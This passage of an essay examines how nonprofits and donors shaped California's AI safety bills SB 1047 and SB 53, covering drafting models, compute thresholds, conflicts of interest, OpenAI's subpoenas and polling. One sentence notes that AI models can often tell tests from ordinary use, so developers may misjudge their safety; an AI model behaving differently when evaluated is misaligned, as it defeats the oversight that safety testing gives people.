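Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, makes the broadest argument about such money in *Just Giving* (2018). He begins with John D. Rockefeller, who asked Congress in 1910 to charter a foundation. Many politicians thought a permanent private fortune devoted to public purposes endangered democracy. Rockefeller's advisers offered concessions, including a veto over trustees for a panel that included the president and the chief justice. Congress still refused, and Rockefeller got his charter from New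 York in 1913 without those limits.

Reich thinks the critics saw a real problem. Unlike companies and politicians, foundations have no customers or voters to hold them accountable. A donor can set a foundation's purposes forever, and the foundation has to disclose very little. If a donor who pays tax at 35 percent gives $1 million to a charity, the tax deduction saves the donor $350,000, so other taxpayers in effect cover about a third of a gift whose purpose they had no part in choosing. Reich concludes that democratic citizens should examine the power of large foundations, even when the foundations use it well.

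Reich argues that foundations have a legitimate job, and he does not conclude that society should abolish them. In his view, they can pay for long, risky experiments in social policy, then submit the successful ones to the public, which decides through its government whether to adopt them. Foundations suit this job because they can wait for results and risk failure, while companies avoid projects that will not make money for decades and officials avoid experiments that might fail before the next election. Reich also gives some weight to pluralism, the idea that many donors with different tastes will support causes that a majority would neglect.

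Early grants for AI safety fit this defense well. Coefficient Giving began to fund the field about a decade ago, when few voters had heard of it and no government agency was responsible for it. Berger's separate argument, that philanthropy can move faster than government, is weaker. Officials may be slow because they have to consult the people a rule would affect, and a donor who avoids that delay also avoids the consultation.

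The pluralism argument is weaker here because the field does not have many independent donors with different tastes. One grantmaker supplied more than 70 percent of the field's money in 2025. The newer donors may improve this, though several made their money at the same two companies.

Bills are a harder case, because Reich's defense depends on the public's freedom to refuse. A foundation that pays for research and lets a nonprofit turn it into a bill has done what he asks, since legislators can reject the bill. But the public's answer is a weaker test of the experiment when the same side also pays for the poll that shows support, the lobbyist who counts the votes and the campaign that elects the bill's author. The safety side's $44.4 million in election spending is not an experiment. Its donors can defend it as a reply to industry's money, as Eliosoff does, but that only defends fighting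 on equal terms and doesn't show that either side should have so much influence.

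## Claims of expertise and how legislatures can test them

Donors decide which groups can afford to write bills, but legislators accept the drafts mainly because the groups know things that legislators don't. Few legislators can judge for themselves how much computing power makes an AI model dangerous, or which DNA sequences a seller should refuse to make. A drafter who can answer these questions also gains influence over the rest of the law, including the parts that depend on values.

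### How a skilled drafter gains from a good bill

*Policy-Development Monopolies* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2018) studies a decision maker who depends on a single skilled group for well-made proposals. One of its examples is a state legislature with term limits. According to the R Street Institute (2019), studies consistently find that legislators in states with term limits defer more to lobbyists, agency officials and governors.

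They set out the simplest case in a companion paper, *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (2015). Every policy has a position and a quality. The position is a point on a line, for example from no regulation to very strict regulation, and people disagree about the best point. Quality covers what everybody wants, such as lower costs and honest administration. If a policy has position y and quality q, a person whose ideal position is x gets this payoff:

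payoff = q − (x − y)²

Two assumptions give the drafter its power. The first is that only the drafter can supply quality, and that each unit takes more effort than it is worth to the drafter, so the drafter supplies quality only to get its policy adopted. The second is that quality is specific to one proposal, so a legislator who takes the draft but changes its policy position loses the quality.

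Suppose a legislator's ideal position is 0, a nonprofit's is 1, and quality costs the nonprofit 2 per unit. Current law has position 0 and quality 0, which is worth 0 to the legislator and −1 to the nonprofit. To win her support for any other position, the nonprofit has to add enough quality to make up for that position's distance from her ideal. The table shows what this costs the nonprofit.

| Position offered | Quality needed | Cost to the nonprofit | Legislator's payoff | Nonprofit's payoff after costs |
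|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 1.125 | 0 | −0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The nonprofit does best by offering position 0.5 with quality 0.25, which raises its payoff by 0.5. The legislator is no better or worse off, because the new law works better than the old one but its position is one she likes less, and the two effects cancel out. If the nonprofit were more skilled and quality cost it only 1.25 per unit, it would offer position 0.8 with quality 0.64. That law would be much better made but still worth 0 to her. The nonprofit keeps the whole benefit of its skill, without lying to her or bribing her, because she has no other source of that skill.

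### What a rival drafter changes

Now suppose a group whose ideal is −1 writes a bill with position −0.25 and quality 0.2. The bill is worth about 0.14 to the legislator, so she prefers it to the nonprofit's offer, which is worth 0. The nonprofit could win her back by moving its bill from position 0.5 to 0.3 and keeping the quality at 0.25, which would make the bill worth 0.16 to her. Hirsch and Shotts found in *Competitive Policy Development* (2015) that rivalry helps the decision maker most when the drafters strongly disagree, because both then care enough to invest in quality.

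The groups may have to write without seeing each other's drafts. Hirsch (2023), in *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism*, shows that this makes the result unpredictable, because a group that was sure to lose would not write a bill and one that was sure to win would work less on its quality. The legislator always gains when drafters compete, although the work on the losing bill is wasted and each drafter would rather have no rival.

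Hirsch also found that the more extreme of two groups writes bills more often, and its bills tend to be both more extreme and better for the legislator. As that group becomes still more extreme, its rival drops out more often, but the legislator does even better. The extreme group keeps investing because it fears that a moderate bill might appear and win. So a legislature that receives only one bill may still benefit from competition if another group could have written one. This depends on the losers caring about the law they get. Otherwise, the advantage of having one very extreme drafter disappears.

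A governor with a veto can have a similar effect. Suppose the nonprofit must satisfy both the legislator and a governor whose ideal is −0.5. Its best offer is now position 0.25 with quality of about 0.31, which is worth 0.25 to the legislator. But if the governor's ideal is −1, the nonprofit does best by writing nothing. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had a little of both effects, since it killed that bill and led to a more moderate one, SB 53. The model assumes that sponsors know what the governor will accept, though, and in 2024 they did not.

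Two of the model's assumptions are too strong for many real bills. Legislators can often change a draft's position without losing its quality. Congress rewrote the formula for distributing acid rain allowances, and the market that the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) had helped design still worked. EDF therefore had less power over that law than the model predicts.

Hirsch and Shotts's model assumes that the legislator can see how good each proposal is. Older models of expertise instead assume that the expert knows something about the world that the decision maker doesn't. They often conclude that a legislature should protect its experts, so that they have a reason to learn things and report them truthfully, whereas Hirsch and Shotts favor exposing them to rivals. That advice suits a drafter whose work others can judge, so it matters which claims a legislature can check.

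### Which claims a legislature can check

Claims about legal drafting are the easiest to check. Legislatures employ lawyers, opponents have reason to look for mistakes, and anyone can apply a clause to a hypothetical case before the vote. In Illinois, asking whether an employee who scans a finger 500 times a year suffers one violation or 500 would have exposed the gap in the biometric privacy law. Such tests can show legislators where a clause is unclear, though they still cannot be sure how judges will read it.

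Claims about an industry, such as what a rule would cost, are harder to check because the people who know the answer have a stake in it. A legislature can ask companies whose interests conflict. R.J. Reynolds readily pointed out how the tobacco bill would help Philip Morris, and small DNA companies could point out how a screening bill would help the larger competitors that support it. A legislature can also compare an industry's earlier forecasts, such as those of the cost of cutting sulfur, with what happened.

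Companies often answer such questions by saying that the information is secret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the experts Newsom convened after the veto, offers a useful test of that claim. It points out that publishing what a company's competitors already know does the company little or no harm. A company can give truly sensitive information to the government in confidence, if the government can keep it safe.

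Scientific forecasts are the hardest claims to check before a vote, especially forecasts of a disaster that has not happened. Legislators can still assess them without waiting for the disaster. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. That prediction rests on physics that scientists had tested in other ways, and legislators can ask whether a drafter's forecast has comparable support. They can also ask what the drafter expects to happen in the next year or two, and write into the law a duty to collect evidence on whether it does.

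### Compute and cost as signs of danger

SB 1047's sponsors set thresholds of 10^26 calculations and $100 million, using computing power as a sign of danger and cost as a sign that a developer could afford the duties. Compute was a conventional choice. President Biden's executive order on AI also used 10^26, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The tenfold difference suggests that officials were making reasonable guesses, since nobody had measured the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

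Bommasani and colleagues would ask when the number can be known, how easily it can be measured and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three. Developers can estimate it before training and count it with accepted methods, and data center operators can sometimes confirm it. This is a strong defense of the sponsors, because SB 1047 put duties on developers before training began, when a model's abilities could not yet be tested and compute was one of the few things anyone could know.

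Compute is a poor guide to risk, however. Image and text models need very different amounts, and the total doesn't reflect how many people use a model or for what. It also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions, which now accounts for much of the progress. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 calculations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers had been increasing the compute for their best models about fourfold each year, so the threshold would have covered more and more models that were no longer exceptional.

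Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone, and that it works best as an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. By that standard, the March 2024 text of SB 1047 was better than the later one, because it also considered how well a model performed and whether its developer could show that it was safe. This closer look was weak because developers certified their own models, but removing it left the bill to sort models by thresholds alone.

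The $100 million threshold had a different weakness, which is that cost is harder to compare than compute. A company that owns its chips and one that rents them can report different costs for the same training run. SB 53's revenue threshold is easier to check, but the experts had warned against general measures of a company's size, pointing out that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

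Newsom was right in 2024 that a model's size is an imperfect sign of danger, but the better measures were not ready. The experts thought it was promising to test models for dangerous abilities and to count how widely people use them. But nobody had agreed on which tests to trust, and use is hard to count because developers who publish their models may not know who uses them.

### When scientists disagree

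A threshold only matters if the danger is real, and leading scientists disagreed about that. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on AI, led an international report by 96 experts on the safety of advanced AI. They agreed that AI was already causing some harms, such as scams, biased decisions and privacy breaches. They agreed much less about hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Some thought serious harm from these was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

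A legislator can't settle such a dispute, but she can find out what it is about. Bommasani and colleagues trace it to two questions: what the models can do, and how far those abilities would help someone cause harm. People can test the first question fairly directly, and the results soon supported those who had expected rapid progress. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on one test. In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected its models soon to be able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

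The second question is harder, because answering questions about viruses is only part of making a weapon. The experts suggest comparing what people can do with a model to what they could already do with, for example, a search engine. This helps, but a legislator who insists on proof of extra danger before acting may get it too late. Bengio's team called this the "evidence dilemma." Rules that make companies gather and report evidence are a sensible response, since they burden companies little if the danger turns out to be small.

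Most of the evidence in this debate came from the companies. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about their products, which left legislators without facts they needed. They say they are not accusing AI companies of the same thing. Some commenters on their draft thought even the comparison was unfair, because AI developers publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. That is a real difference, but the developers still choose what to test and what to publish.

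The experts wanted whistleblower protections, legally protected outside testing, and a system for reporting incidents. None of these is a complete answer. The federal cybersecurity agency expected its own mandatory reporting system to cost billions of dollars over ten years, and some studies find that people often fail to report drug reactions even when the law requires it. Developers may also not know how safe their own models are, because models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

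### The Gray Swan episode

Experts outside the AI companies can also have a stake in a bill. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security products. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the center's lobbying arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047. On July 19, Sanjana Friedman reported in the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) that this could be a significant conflict of interest, because Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to providing the audit data that the bill would require. Friedman also noted that the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

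Six days later Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on the bill, was not an auditing company and would not become one. It said Hendrycks would give up his whole stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict." Fortune (2024) reports that he announced the decision on X. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, puts the equity at about $20 million, though a newly launched company is hard to value.

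Hendrycks had another tie to the industry. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (June 2024) identified him as the safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, a developer that the bill could have covered. He says he holds no xAI shares and takes a salary of $1 a year, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*.

The critics had a fair point, since any law that requires audits creates customers for companies that help developers pass them. Gray Swan's promise not to become an auditor was a weak answer because a company can change its plans. Hendrycks answered the criticism much better by giving up his shares, because he could no longer profit from them whatever Gray Swan later sold. But he did so only after a journalist wrote about them. A committee could avoid this problem by asking every outside drafter, at the first hearing, to list any investments in companies the bill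 would affect.

His stake was a good reason to check his claims, but it didn't make them false. The experts chosen by Newsom, who had vetoed the bill, also supported outside evaluation. If a stake were enough to dismiss a claim, opponents could use an expert's ties to block a finding without disproving it, as when cigarette makers sued over the scientists on the FDA's menthol committee.

### The governor's experts

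In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly attacked SB 1047, so the bill's supporters had some reason to worry about their advice. All 23 people credited with the resulting report came from those three institutions, and none represented a safety group, an AI company or a union.

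The group reduced this problem by letting others criticize its work. Twenty-four outside experts, including Bengio and several law professors, reviewed the draft it published on March 18, 2025. The group also received more than 60 comments through a form it posted. Universities, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. The final report, published on June 17, summarizes the main objections, including some that the group rejected. But it does not identify who raised them, so readers can't tell which companies or groups asked for what.

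The comments had some effect. Newsom's group strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on compute, added material on protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and included new evidence about biological risk and loss of control. It also advised the state to begin with a narrow definition of incidents so that officials would not receive more reports than they could handle. Because the group published principles instead of a bill, legislators could not take up an unfinished text the way some had with the 2001 emergency health powers act.

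"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" states that it does not argue for or against any particular legislation. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) nevertheless contrasted the report with a bill that President Trump supported. Senator Wiener then used the report to expand SB 53. The table compares the experts' main advice with the law that Newsom signed in September.

| Subject | What the experts advised | What SB 53 does |
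|---|---|---|
| Public information | Developers publish their safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety policy and a report on each new model |
| Incidents | Developers must report them, and users may | Developers must report them, and members of the public may |
| Whistleblowers | Clear protection, including for contractors | Protects only employees responsible for the most serious safety risks |
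| Outside testing | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for testers | Companies say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Who is covered | Compute as a first filter, and no general measure of company size | Compute, plus revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| Keeping up to date | A way to change both the numbers and the measures | A state department may only advise the legislature |

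The experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The legislature followed their advice on publishing and reporting, but it dropped or weakened the parts that would have let outsiders check what the companies said.

The group probably did not originate the ideas that survived. Its report mentions that legislators in New York and Illinois were already considering bills requiring companies to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. The group more likely made the ideas acceptable to Newsom, who could sign a bill based on advice he had asked for. In the terms of Hirsch and Shotts's model, he got a second source of expertise, which left him less dependent on the sponsors and the companies.

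Congress gained a lasting source of expertise in 1974, when it created the Congressional Budget Office. The office gives members an alternative to the executive branch's figures, and Congress sets its priorities. California legislators did not gain a lasting source of their own. Hirsch warns that even neutral expert staff shift power toward whoever decides how to use them. In California, the governor chose the experts and their subject, and the experts had no formal role in the final bargaining over SB 53.

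## Who can hold a nonprofit drafter to account

Californians elected the governor who chose the experts behind the 2025 report, but they did not elect Encode or the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. Critics of advocacy groups often start from this point. In 2000 *The Economist* asked of an international aid charity, "Who elected Oxfam?" The question is harder to answer for a group that writes statutes, because a statute binds people who have never heard of the group.

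### Speaking for people who did not ask

One reply is that elections are only one way to represent people. Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others accept or reject. Suppose a nonprofit tells a committee that parents want its bill on AI chatbots. The nonprofit is both the maker of the claim and its subject, the one who stands for others. The object is the nonprofit's picture of parents as worried people who want rules, the referent is the real parents, and the audience is the committee. The picture always simplifies, so parents can dispute it, which Saward calls "reading back." But the claim can also silence parents, because a committee that thinks it has heard from them may not consult them.

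Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. The political theorist Laura Montanaro agrees in *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2017) that self-appointed representatives can be democratic, though not all of them are. But people can reject a drafter's claim to represent them only if they know about it, and the members of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids did not know that it was bargaining with Philip Morris.

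Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask who has the right to hold the powerful accountable. For them, accountability means that some people may set standards for an actor, judge whether it met them and punish it if it did not. On a delegation model, that right belongs to whoever gave the actor its power. On a participation model, it belongs to the people whom the actor's decisions affect. Voters in a democracy both grant power and are affected by its use, so elections satisfy either model. With an outside drafter, these are different groups. The legislator who introduces the bill gave the drafter its influence, but the law affects the companies, workers and schools that must obey it.

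Grant and Keohane list seven ways to hold an actor accountable: through its own superiors, outside supervisors, funders, courts, markets, peer organizations and public reputation. Few nonprofits have formal procedures that make them answer to anyone except donors and members. Beyond that, accountability depends mainly on reputation, which restrains a weak group better than a strong one. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from sinking an oil installation in the North Sea, saying that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil. Greenpeace later admitted that this figure was far too high, but by then the campaign had badly harmed Shell.

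All seven accountability mechanisms work after the fact, whereas checks and balances work beforehand by requiring someone else's cooperation. Grant and Keohane were writing about world politics, where such checks are weak, but a nonprofit drafting a bill for an American state legislature needs a legislator to introduce it, two houses to pass it and usually a governor to sign it. The nonprofit therefore faces more obstacles than an aid group does abroad, if the people who can stop the bill understand its text.

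### Power instead of representation

Many groups deny that they represent anyone. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, searched the websites of 15 of the largest aid and development organizations and found none that claimed to represent the poor. If a critic accuses such a group of representing people badly, it will reply that it was only offering its opinion. Rubenstein therefore prefers to ask whether the group misused its power to shape what governments do.

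Rubenstein's main example is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires companies to trace whether minerals in their products helped finance the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. She writes that two nonprofits, the Enough Project and Global Witness, drafted it, but her source is a blog post by Laura Seay, one of their critics. Congolese activists and academics had warned that mining companies would leave and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their work. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, but the Enough Project disputes it.

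She describes four misuses of power. The table adds a parallel for each from American lawmaking.

| Misuse of power | Rubenstein's case | Parallel in American lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Harming poor people's basic interests | Congolese miners who lost their income | People whom a state could confine under the 2001 model health act |
| Displacing those with a better claim to speak | Congolese groups that Congress hardly heard | Whistleblower groups with no evident say in the last cuts to SB 53 |
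| Keeping the ability to interfere at will | Congolese groups that felt they had to work with "very influential" nonprofits | Tobacco control groups afraid to criticize the Campaign, if Michael Siegel was right |
| Making "lowball" offers, which people accept only because injustice left them nothing better | Oxfam, if it used its money to set the terms of a report written with three Ghanaian groups | A national group that pays a poor local one to endorse a finished bill |

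Her account carries over to lawmaking fairly well, and she suspects some of it applies to other kinds of organization. It covers drafters who claim to be merely experts, since experts can displace people too. It also explains why the same conduct is worse in some places than others. Ghana's government and nonprofits argued back against Oxfam's report, so "No one elected Oxfam, but Oxfam was constrained in other ways." The Congolese had no such chance to argue back in the American debate. Most people bound by an American bill can at least vote for someone who votes on it.

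But her standard is too weak for drafters. A group could harm nobody's basic interests, displace nobody and still help decide what millions of people must do, and those people can reasonably want a say as well as protection from harm. This part of the "who elected you" objection still holds, although it applies most strongly to a legislator who adopts a text without understanding it. Her advice to step back for better representatives is also hard to follow when there are none. Nobody has organized the future victims of an AI disaster, so a safety group that speaks about them displaces few people. But the contractors whom SB 53 left unprotected had groups ready to speak for them.

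### Checks inside the group and the legislature

Members can quit the group or vote out its board, and the board can fire the staff who wrote a bad bill. These powers can stop a group from straying far from its supporters' views, but only if they learn of it in time. They do little for outsiders, because members usually want the same law as the group. In expert groups with no voting members, only the board can hold the staff to account, and it is likely to share their aims.

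Donors have a stronger sanction because they can close a group, as the Center for AI Policy's donors in effect did. But they act for their own reasons and need not explain them, so the group may learn little about how to write a better bill. Donors are also no more subject to the law than anyone else.

Voters can remove the bill's author, but a California senator answers to about a fortieth of the state's people and writes laws for all of them. Few voters choose a legislator because of one technical bill. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), a July poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 47 percent of Californians said a representative's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote. It would make 38 percent more likely to vote for the representative and 16 percent less likely, by their own account. A legislator reading those figures had little to fear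 from carrying the bill, whatever its details.

Unlike the other checks, hearings and amendments can change a bill's text. An Assembly committee removed self-certification from SB 1047 after the sponsors had accepted it for months. This check fails when nobody asks questions, as on the Illinois House floor in 2008, or when the real bargaining happens elsewhere. It also fails when committee staff already agree with the drafter, because they then improve the bill without questioning its premises.

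### Opponents, reporters and judges

Opposing lobbyists are often the only people outside the drafting group who read every line. On SB 1047, they found a real weakness in how the bill treated companies that publish their models. They also had the resources to make themselves heard. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom and that the startup investor Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. The three who represented parts of Silicon Valley had taken about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, their investors and other software firms whose trade groups opposed the bill.

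Opponents of a bill can hold its drafter to account, but they are protecting themselves from losses and have no duty to describe the bill fairly. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that possible misrepresentations of the text influenced the final amendment. This check also disappears when a bill threatens nobody rich, or when those it threatens don't realize it, as with the Illinois biometric privacy law.

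Reporters can expose what a drafter hides, and they sometimes get results quickly. Dan Hendrycks gave up his shares in Gray Swan within a week of a critical article. But reporters cover only a few of the thousands of bills, and people can respond to exposure by becoming more secretive, as some California offices apparently did after the *Mercury News* investigation.

Courts can strike down a law or block it temporarily, as a federal judge did with California's children's design code. But judges decide whether a law violates the Constitution or a higher statute, not whether it is good policy. They also act late, and the drafter usually pays nothing. The state pays to defend the law, and people who relied on it lose its protection if it is struck down or blocked.

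### The OpenAI subpoenas

A company can also use the courts against a drafter it dislikes. In 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and Encode had publicly sided with him in the case. OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one of the subpoenas to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, during dinner. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, OpenAI wanted documents on any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin replied that there were none. He kept quiet about the subpoena until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want to distract from the bill.

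Tyler Johnston, who founded the small watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma. In Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), he said it amounted to a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner and former employee the group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode's support for Musk and its incomplete disclosure of funding raised fair questions. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he added that companies routinely use sheriffs to serve subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on "harmonization" with other standards.

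Kwon had a point about funding, because Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and legislators would have wanted to know if he had secretly paid for Encode's work. But OpenAI did not need a list of the congressional offices a group had talked to in order to find out whether Musk funded it. Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered, "man I wish." OpenAI was also in a poor position to complain about hidden backers, because it had funded a child safety coalition that did not tell the groups it recruited about the funding.

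The subpoenas did not silence either group. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3 Codex model. OpenAI defended its safety tests, and Calvin publicly rejected the company's reading of its own safety plan. Johnston had so far avoided handing over everything OpenAI asked for, but Hayden Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that every insurer he approached refused to cover his group's legal costs. At least one said this was because of the fight between OpenAI and Musk. A large organization could pay those costs itself, but one more legal demand could shut down a group of a few people, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

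### What the polls on SB 1047 measured

Drafters often point to a poll when critics object that nobody elected them. In Saward's terms, a poll is evidence for the drafters' picture of the public, but whoever writes the question helps shape that picture. SB 1047 is an unusually good test of this because both sides polled Californians on it within five months.

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm paid for a May survey, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The AI Policy Institute ran its own poll in July. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted an August poll, which Rosenblatt (2024) describes in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. After supporters and opponents of SB 1047 had attacked each other's questions, the AI Policy Institute's director wrote new ones with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support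 SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| 2024 poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, for a sponsor | Companies must test whether AI could cause "catastrophic harm to society"; no argument against | 77% | Not given |
| July, by a group favoring regulation | Supporters warn of cyberattacks and biological weapons; opponents warn of "red tape" and harm to small developers | 59% | 20% |
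| August, for business opponents | Startups could pay huge fines for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats"; no argument in favor | 28% | 46% |
| September, by a supporter and a critic | Supporters warn of cyberattacks and biological weapons; opponents warn of "centralization of power" and harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

Support differed by 49 points between the two one-sided questions. The polls that gave both sides' arguments differed by only three points, within their margins of error, even though a critic helped write the later one. About 60 percent is therefore the best estimate of support among Californians who had just read a short, fair description.

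The Chamber's question was the worst of the four. A spokeswoman told the *Prospect* that its wording came from the bill, but the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a small startup had almost no chance of paying those fines. Senator Wiener called it a push poll, a question written to change opinions instead of measuring them. The sponsor's question described the bill more accurately but left out its drawbacks. After its pollster told respondents more about the main provisions, again without arguments against them, support rose to 82 percent.

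Even a fair poll shows less than drafters tend to claim. No respondent in any of the polls read the bill. In July, 38 percent were unsure how their legislators should vote, a large share for people who had just read a summary. Respondents also liked the bill's goals more than its means of carrying them out. Requiring safety measures had 74 percent support, but a new state office to oversee developers had 53 percent. In September, when respondents heard which well-known people were on each side, the margin narrowed to 48 percent to 33.

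Both sides used poll results to bargain over the bill's text as well as to pass or kill it. AIPI's *Poll*, from early August, reported 65 percent support for the bill as written and presented this as a reason to reject Anthropic's amendments. It is doubtful that respondents who have read two sentences about a bill can choose between drafts of it. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) surveyed voters nationwide, most of whom were not Newsom's constituents.

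Legislators still take notice of polls. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who writes AI bills, told KQED that AI rules were "polling at astronomical rates." GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that most voters wanted Massachusetts to lead on AI safety standards without waiting for other states or Congress. Such results are good evidence that a drafter is working on something the public cares about, but almost no evidence of whether the bill's penalties, definitions and exemptions are right.

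### Letters from small groups

Organizations that read a bill and write to the committee give legislators better information than a poll does. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation*, a working paper from the University of California, Riverside, studied 1,914 climate-related bills in the California Assembly from 2001 to 2020. Letters came from 5,713 organizations, which the researchers sorted by issue and by type, such as environmental citizen groups or farm businesses. They then scored each bill on how many letters of support it had and how varied the writers were:

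score = √(S + 1) × ln(N + 1)

S is the number of supporting letters from groups that were not major lobbyists. N is the effective number of kinds of group, which is 1 divided by the sum of each kind's squared share of the letters. Suppose ten small groups each send a letter. If all ten are the same kind, N is 1 and the score is 2.3. If six are one kind and the other four are each a different kind, the squared shares add up to 0.4, so N is 2.5 and the score is 4.2. If all ten are different kinds, N is 10 and the score is almost 8.

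With other factors held equal, a bill with a score of 0, meaning no letters, had about a 52 percent chance of getting through committee, compared with 84 percent for a bill with a score of 7. The gap was widest when no major lobbyist wrote in support, and it disappeared when ten or more did. Legislators seem to learn most from a small group's letter when powerful groups have not already told them the same thing.

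The researchers report an association, which may not be entirely causal. Popular bills attract more letters, and the lobbying records do not show which side each lobbyist took. The results may not hold for other subjects. But the pattern suggests that a drafter gains from winning over people unlike itself, so it has a reason to consult them.

It also gives a drafter a reason to collect signatures. The researchers could not tell which writers had coordinated, and a sponsor can send fifty friendly groups a letter to sign. A committee could ask each group whether it has seen the current text and whether the sponsor has paid it. The outdated list of SB 53's supporters in September 2025 shows why the first question matters.

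### Rules that could help

The simplest rule would require every bill to name the outside group that proposed or drafted it. California's voluntary listing is only weak evidence for such a rule, and naming the sponsor there helped defeat the Highway Patrol flare bill but not the faucet bill. A binding rule would also need a definition that covers cases like Senator Hill's aircraft tax bill. Asking who supplied any of the text is harder to evade than asking who the sponsor is.

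The European Union regulates access instead. Organizations that lobby its institutions sign a public transparency register, where they state their goals and lobbying budgets. Since 2014, members of the European Commission and their closest staff have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists and to meet only registered ones. Anyone can therefore count how often a company or a charity met them, which is impossible in Sacramento. The rules have serious gaps. Fight Impunity, the nonprofit at the center of a bribery scandal in the European Parliament in 2022, had not registered. The EU's own auditors reported in 2024 that the rules missed unplanned meetings, phone calls and emails. The Commission has since extended its meeting rules to all its managers, but a drafter can still avoid them by emailing its proposed text, which is the most important contact it has with officials.

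The Uniform Law Commission, which has written model state laws since 1892, drafts them in the open. State governments appoint its members, who are lawyers. A committee posts drafts and lets observers attend its meetings and comment. The full commission must then consider an act line by line at two or more annual meetings before the states' delegations vote on it. The Uniform Commercial Code, which the commission wrote with the American Law Institute, governs sales and loans in nearly every state.

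An open drafting process has not guaranteed adoption. The commission approved a model privacy law in 2021, and by 2024 no state had enacted it, though several had passed privacy laws of their own. Openness doesn't guarantee balanced rules either. The law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argued in 1995 that such bodies tend to produce rules that favor an interest group when only one is active. The process is also slow, and two years is a long time to wait for rules on AI models. SB 1047 went from introduction to veto in under eight months. But the 2001 health act's drafters could have avoided most of their trouble with even a few weeks of public comment before any governor or legislator endorsed the text.

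Small groups have reason to fear disclosure rules. A company with a compliance department can file reports on every meeting, while a nonprofit with three employees has to take the time from its other work. Disclosure can also expose donors to harassment. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members, who risked their jobs and their safety. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep them secret. The Court has been more tolerant of lobbying disclosure, and in 1954 it upheld a federal law that made paid lobbyists report who was paying them.

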